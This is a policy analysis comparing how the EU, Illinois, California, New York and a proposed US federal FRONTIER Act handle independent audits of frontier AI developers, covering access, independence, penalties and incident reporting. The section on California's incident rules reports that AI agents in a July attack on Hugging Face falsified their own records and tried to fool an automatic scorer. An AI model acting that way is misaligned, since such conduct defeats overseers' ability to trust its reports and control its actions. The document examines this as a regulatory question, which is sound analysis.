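| Who must be audited | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
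| Who qualifies as auditor | Qualified independent evaluators | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors on a state register; the state can also designate expert ones | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An organization with a federal license |
| Who selects and pays | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer | Whoever orders the audit | The developer | The developer |
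| Access owed | "Appropriate" access; the Commission can demand more | Evidence of compliance | None | Records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | The same, with tighter limits on the developer's security rules |
| What the public sees | Summaries of the developer's risk documents, where necessary | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for auditors | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
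| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Loss of designation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | Audits in January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first license |

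### How a European developer can avoid outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but developers may use their own staff. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign must normally have independent evaluators test these models as well.

The code lets a developer rely on its own tests, without outside evaluators, in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified outsiders, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

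The exception for safer models has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, since the developer judges from its own evidence whether outside evaluation is needed. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But a search might also fail because the developer offers qualified evaluators poor terms, such as three days of access and strict control over publication.

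The code is similarly vague about how much an evaluator may see. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and they match these phrases to their three access levels. On their reading, a developer could satisfy the code without showing an outsider the model's internals.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on an evaluator the developer chose. It can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can fine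 a developer that refuses.

This power comes closer to the Gujarat reform than anything else in force, because the Commission would appoint the experts. But it is meant for cases where the Commission already has a reason to look, so it doesn't replace routine audits. The Commission could fine these developers only from August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the year's most serious incident. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market.

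### Illinois and the developer's own promises

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year, a covered developer must hire a third party to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The laws of California and New York, and parts of EU law, generally rely instead on developers to assess and disclose their own risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

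The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The delay gives auditors time to hire and train people. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, says in its summary that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

An auditor under this law judges compliance rather than safety, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The fines are also small, at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a first violation by a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They may worry more about the published report, since customers and investors will read it. But a developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so its auditor has the same reason to be lenient that the audit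 firms in Gujarat had.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing on September 9. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 instructs a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", a mark of expertise in assessing AI risks.

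Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organization. A developer that does may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organization must report its methods to the state every year, along with any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The state can suspend it for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

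*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent safety assessments. McNerney, the bill's author, said California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. The law could help a customer or insurer find a credible auditor, but it gives that auditor no right of access. Developers have one modest reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court can consider a completed audit if someone later sues over harm from the model, though the audit won't decide the case.

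### Why California did not require a report of the July breach

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly.

Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law uses that term only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack did not hurt anyone, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

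A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can meet the definition even if nobody is hurt. However, the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This part of the definition comes closest to covering the July events, since some agents falsified their own records. OpenAI could answer that the agents were in an evaluation. A critic could reply that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But the critic would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

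OpenAI disclosed its role anyway and invited investigators, but another company could have used the same gap to stay silent. New York and Illinois may not have closed it, since MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even without an injury. That would probably have covered the July attack, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident had occurred, so the deadline would do little about a company that is slow to notice one.

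### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The bill's yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. For the largest developers, a licensed auditor would also have to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. An auditor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions, because the question is partly political.

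Several provisions address weaknesses in the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Each report would have to describe any significant limits on the auditor's access, and would also cover models used only inside the company.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could settle disputes over redactions within 30 days after reading the full report. Only the Under Secretary or an attorney general could start the review, so an auditor who thought a redaction was excessive would have to persuade one of them to act. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo seems not to provide anyone to settle such disputes.

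The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check earlier findings, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, whereas METR can only publish its opinion and rely on the developer or the public to respond.

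To get a license under the bill, an organization would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and follow rules on disclosing its funding. But the developer would still select its auditor, and nothing in the bill would stop it from choosing the most lenient license holder. The ban on financial interests applies explicitly only to the yearly audit. Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, so it could not hire Goodfire for that audit, though OpenAI could.

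Congress is unlikely to adopt the bill in its original form. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. The House sent it to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The original text would have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, which would have threatened the Illinois law. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

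The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI was a major issue for voters in November but that it is unclear what Congress will do about it.

### The White House Accord and the unpublished framework

The US executive branch has relied on voluntary agreements. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The Accord is not legally enforceable and does not specify how much access an auditor should have.

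The administration has also written a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that other companies might stay out because they didn't know enough about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

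A company that needs the government's goodwill might feel unable to decline a voluntary review, though "licensing" is a strong word for it. Keeping the exact tests secret would make sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That doesn't justify hiding who is eligible, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. A startup left out of the briefing can't prepare for a process that its larger rivals have already heard about.

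### Governments as auditors

Governments could also audit models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent. Developers trust it enough to let it test unreleased models and switch off their safety filters.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through voluntary agreements. No statute established it, because a Commerce Secretary created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given it a legal basis and the power to license auditors. The July text gives the licensing power to the new Under Secretary instead.

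The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal for mandatory testing in the United States by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The Department of Energy would have to test the most powerful models before developers could release them.

The best argument for public auditors is that they can have powers no contractor should have. A government body could demand records, question employees under oath and act on what it found, without needing a developer to renew its contract. It could also use classified information about biological or nuclear weapons that a private evaluator may never see, and the Department of Energy already runs laboratories with relevant expertise.

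But politicians can influence such a body. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 the American center received a new mandate centered on national security, which included looking for hidden dangers in models from "adversaries". Those are legitimate subjects, but they leave less time for the dangers of American models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses auditors and decide whether to suspend a model. A Secretary could use these powers to speed up AI development, by appointing a lenient official and ignoring an auditor's warning, or to punish a particular company.

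Government audits don't guarantee that the public will see the findings. The administration's review framework is secret, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt government-held assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, though developers would still have to publish redacted versions themselves. If only the government conducted audits, the public might get less information than METR now publishes, particularly if officials classified the findings.

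Expertise is also scarce, and governments usually pay less for it than developers do. The UK institute has built a large technical team anyway, though that did not prevent its accident in July. A small country, or an agency that lost its budget after an election, would find this harder.

These weaknesses are a reason to keep private auditors as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, private organizations would do routine work under public supervision, which is fairly close to the arrangement Brundage and colleagues favor. The Act's approach would be more convincing if the Under Secretary had staff who could test a model. Otherwise, the Under Secretary would have to rely on one private auditor to check another.

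### Whether audits favor large developers

A common objection to mandatory audits is that they protect big companies from smaller rivals that can't afford them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made a broader version of this argument in December, when he said that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

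The thresholds in these laws answer much of this objection. Brundage and colleagues guess that the lightest kind of audit would cost up to $600,000. That is 0.12 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered in Illinois. A company at the lower threshold of the FRONTIER Act would have spent $1 billion on AI over three years. Three such audits would cost it $1.8 million, which adds

1.8 million / 1 billion = 0.18 percent

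to that spending. Even if the continuing assessment cost $5 million a year, it would add only about 0.15 percent to the $10 billion that the smallest company subject to it would have spent over the same period.

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, therefore has good grounds for claiming, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill leaves startups alone. But besides the fee, an audit takes up safety researchers' time and could delay a release. Losing two of these researchers to an audit would affect a developer with 20 of them more than one with 200. So the audits could favor the largest developers over middle-sized ones, even if they don't affect startups.

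The thresholds also exempt some companies that may be dangerous. A company could raise several billion dollars, train a model as capable as its competitors' and have no product to sell. Its revenue would be too low to require an audit under either the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill would still require it to publish a report when it released the model, but no outsider would have to check it.

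The federal FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so the threshold would make more sense if the Under Secretary could also lower it.

### Whether licenses favor established auditors

A federal licensing requirement could also be a barrier for small auditors. To get a license, an organization would have to submit its tests, methods and staff qualifications and show how it would keep them up to date. A large consulting firm already has people who write such applications, but a team of five specialists might have to stop testing models for months to prepare one.

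The timing could make this worse, because once the first auditor with room for clients is licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire a licensed auditor. If only one or two organizations had qualified by then, they could charge high prices and would have little reason to improve. A developer would also struggle to replace a careless auditor.

Some of the bill's provisions would make it easier for small auditors to take part. A license holder could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, so a university team that understands biological risks might not need its own license. The team would still have to follow the same rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Auditors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. This would spare small organizations insurance they could not afford, but it would leave loss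 of the license as the main penalty for careless work. The sponsors evidently expected problems with competition, since the bill would require the Comptroller General to report every year on barriers to entering the market.

The requirement of independence from the AI industry could favor small nonprofits. A strict official might refuse Accenture a license because of its other business with Anthropic. METR would have a stronger case, though the official would also have to consider its free computing credits. The bill doesn't specify how much contact with the industry is too much, and that limit could affect competition more than the application process does.

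The argument for some form of licensing is that without it, developers can hire whoever will write a favorable report for the lowest price. California's register is a lighter version of licensing. At a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature," saying that no objective standards exist for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the register and compared AI auditors to the accountants who check financial statements.

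The Chamber's concern is sensible, because customers may mistake a place on the register for proof of quality. But auditors are unlikely to agree on standards that nobody needs. A register could begin by recording who the auditors are, who pays them and which developers they have worked for. The state could add tests of competence once it knew what good auditing looked like.

### Why developers might support these laws

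MultiState reported that OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as a basis for a national standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before it became law. When companies endorse rules that regulate them, it is reasonable to ask whether the rules serve their interests.

California's legislation gives some reason for suspicion. SB 53 lets developers write the frameworks they must follow and did not require a report of the year's most serious incident. SB 813 allows companies to pay the auditors who assess them. It also requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help decide who is qualified to audit it.

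An early version of SB 813 would have helped developers more directly. If a private organization had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. An organization called Fathom sponsored the bill (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026), so it would be wrong to assume that developers wrote it.

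The innocent explanation is also plausible. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and admits evaluators bears costs that a careless rival avoids. Both the developer and the public gain if the law makes the rival do the same. The developer may also prefer one predictable standard to a different law in every state. As for the working groups, auditors can't set workable rules for testing a frontier model without learning from people who have built one. The state must also invite AI safety experts to these groups.

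The final text of SB 813 partly supports this reading. Lawmakers removed the legal presumption, which was probably the most valuable provision for developers, and an audit is now only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. Industry also did not support all of these measures. The Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405, and Schruers's trade group was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

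A developer gives up very little by supporting a law that requires no audits, so its support is weak evidence of either good faith or capture. Developers' positions on the details that California's agency must settle by 2028 will be more revealing. For example, the engineers in the agency's working groups could argue for conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to disqualify their own companies' current auditors, or for rules that let those auditors continue. If the agency publishes what each company asked for, outsiders can judge for themselves.
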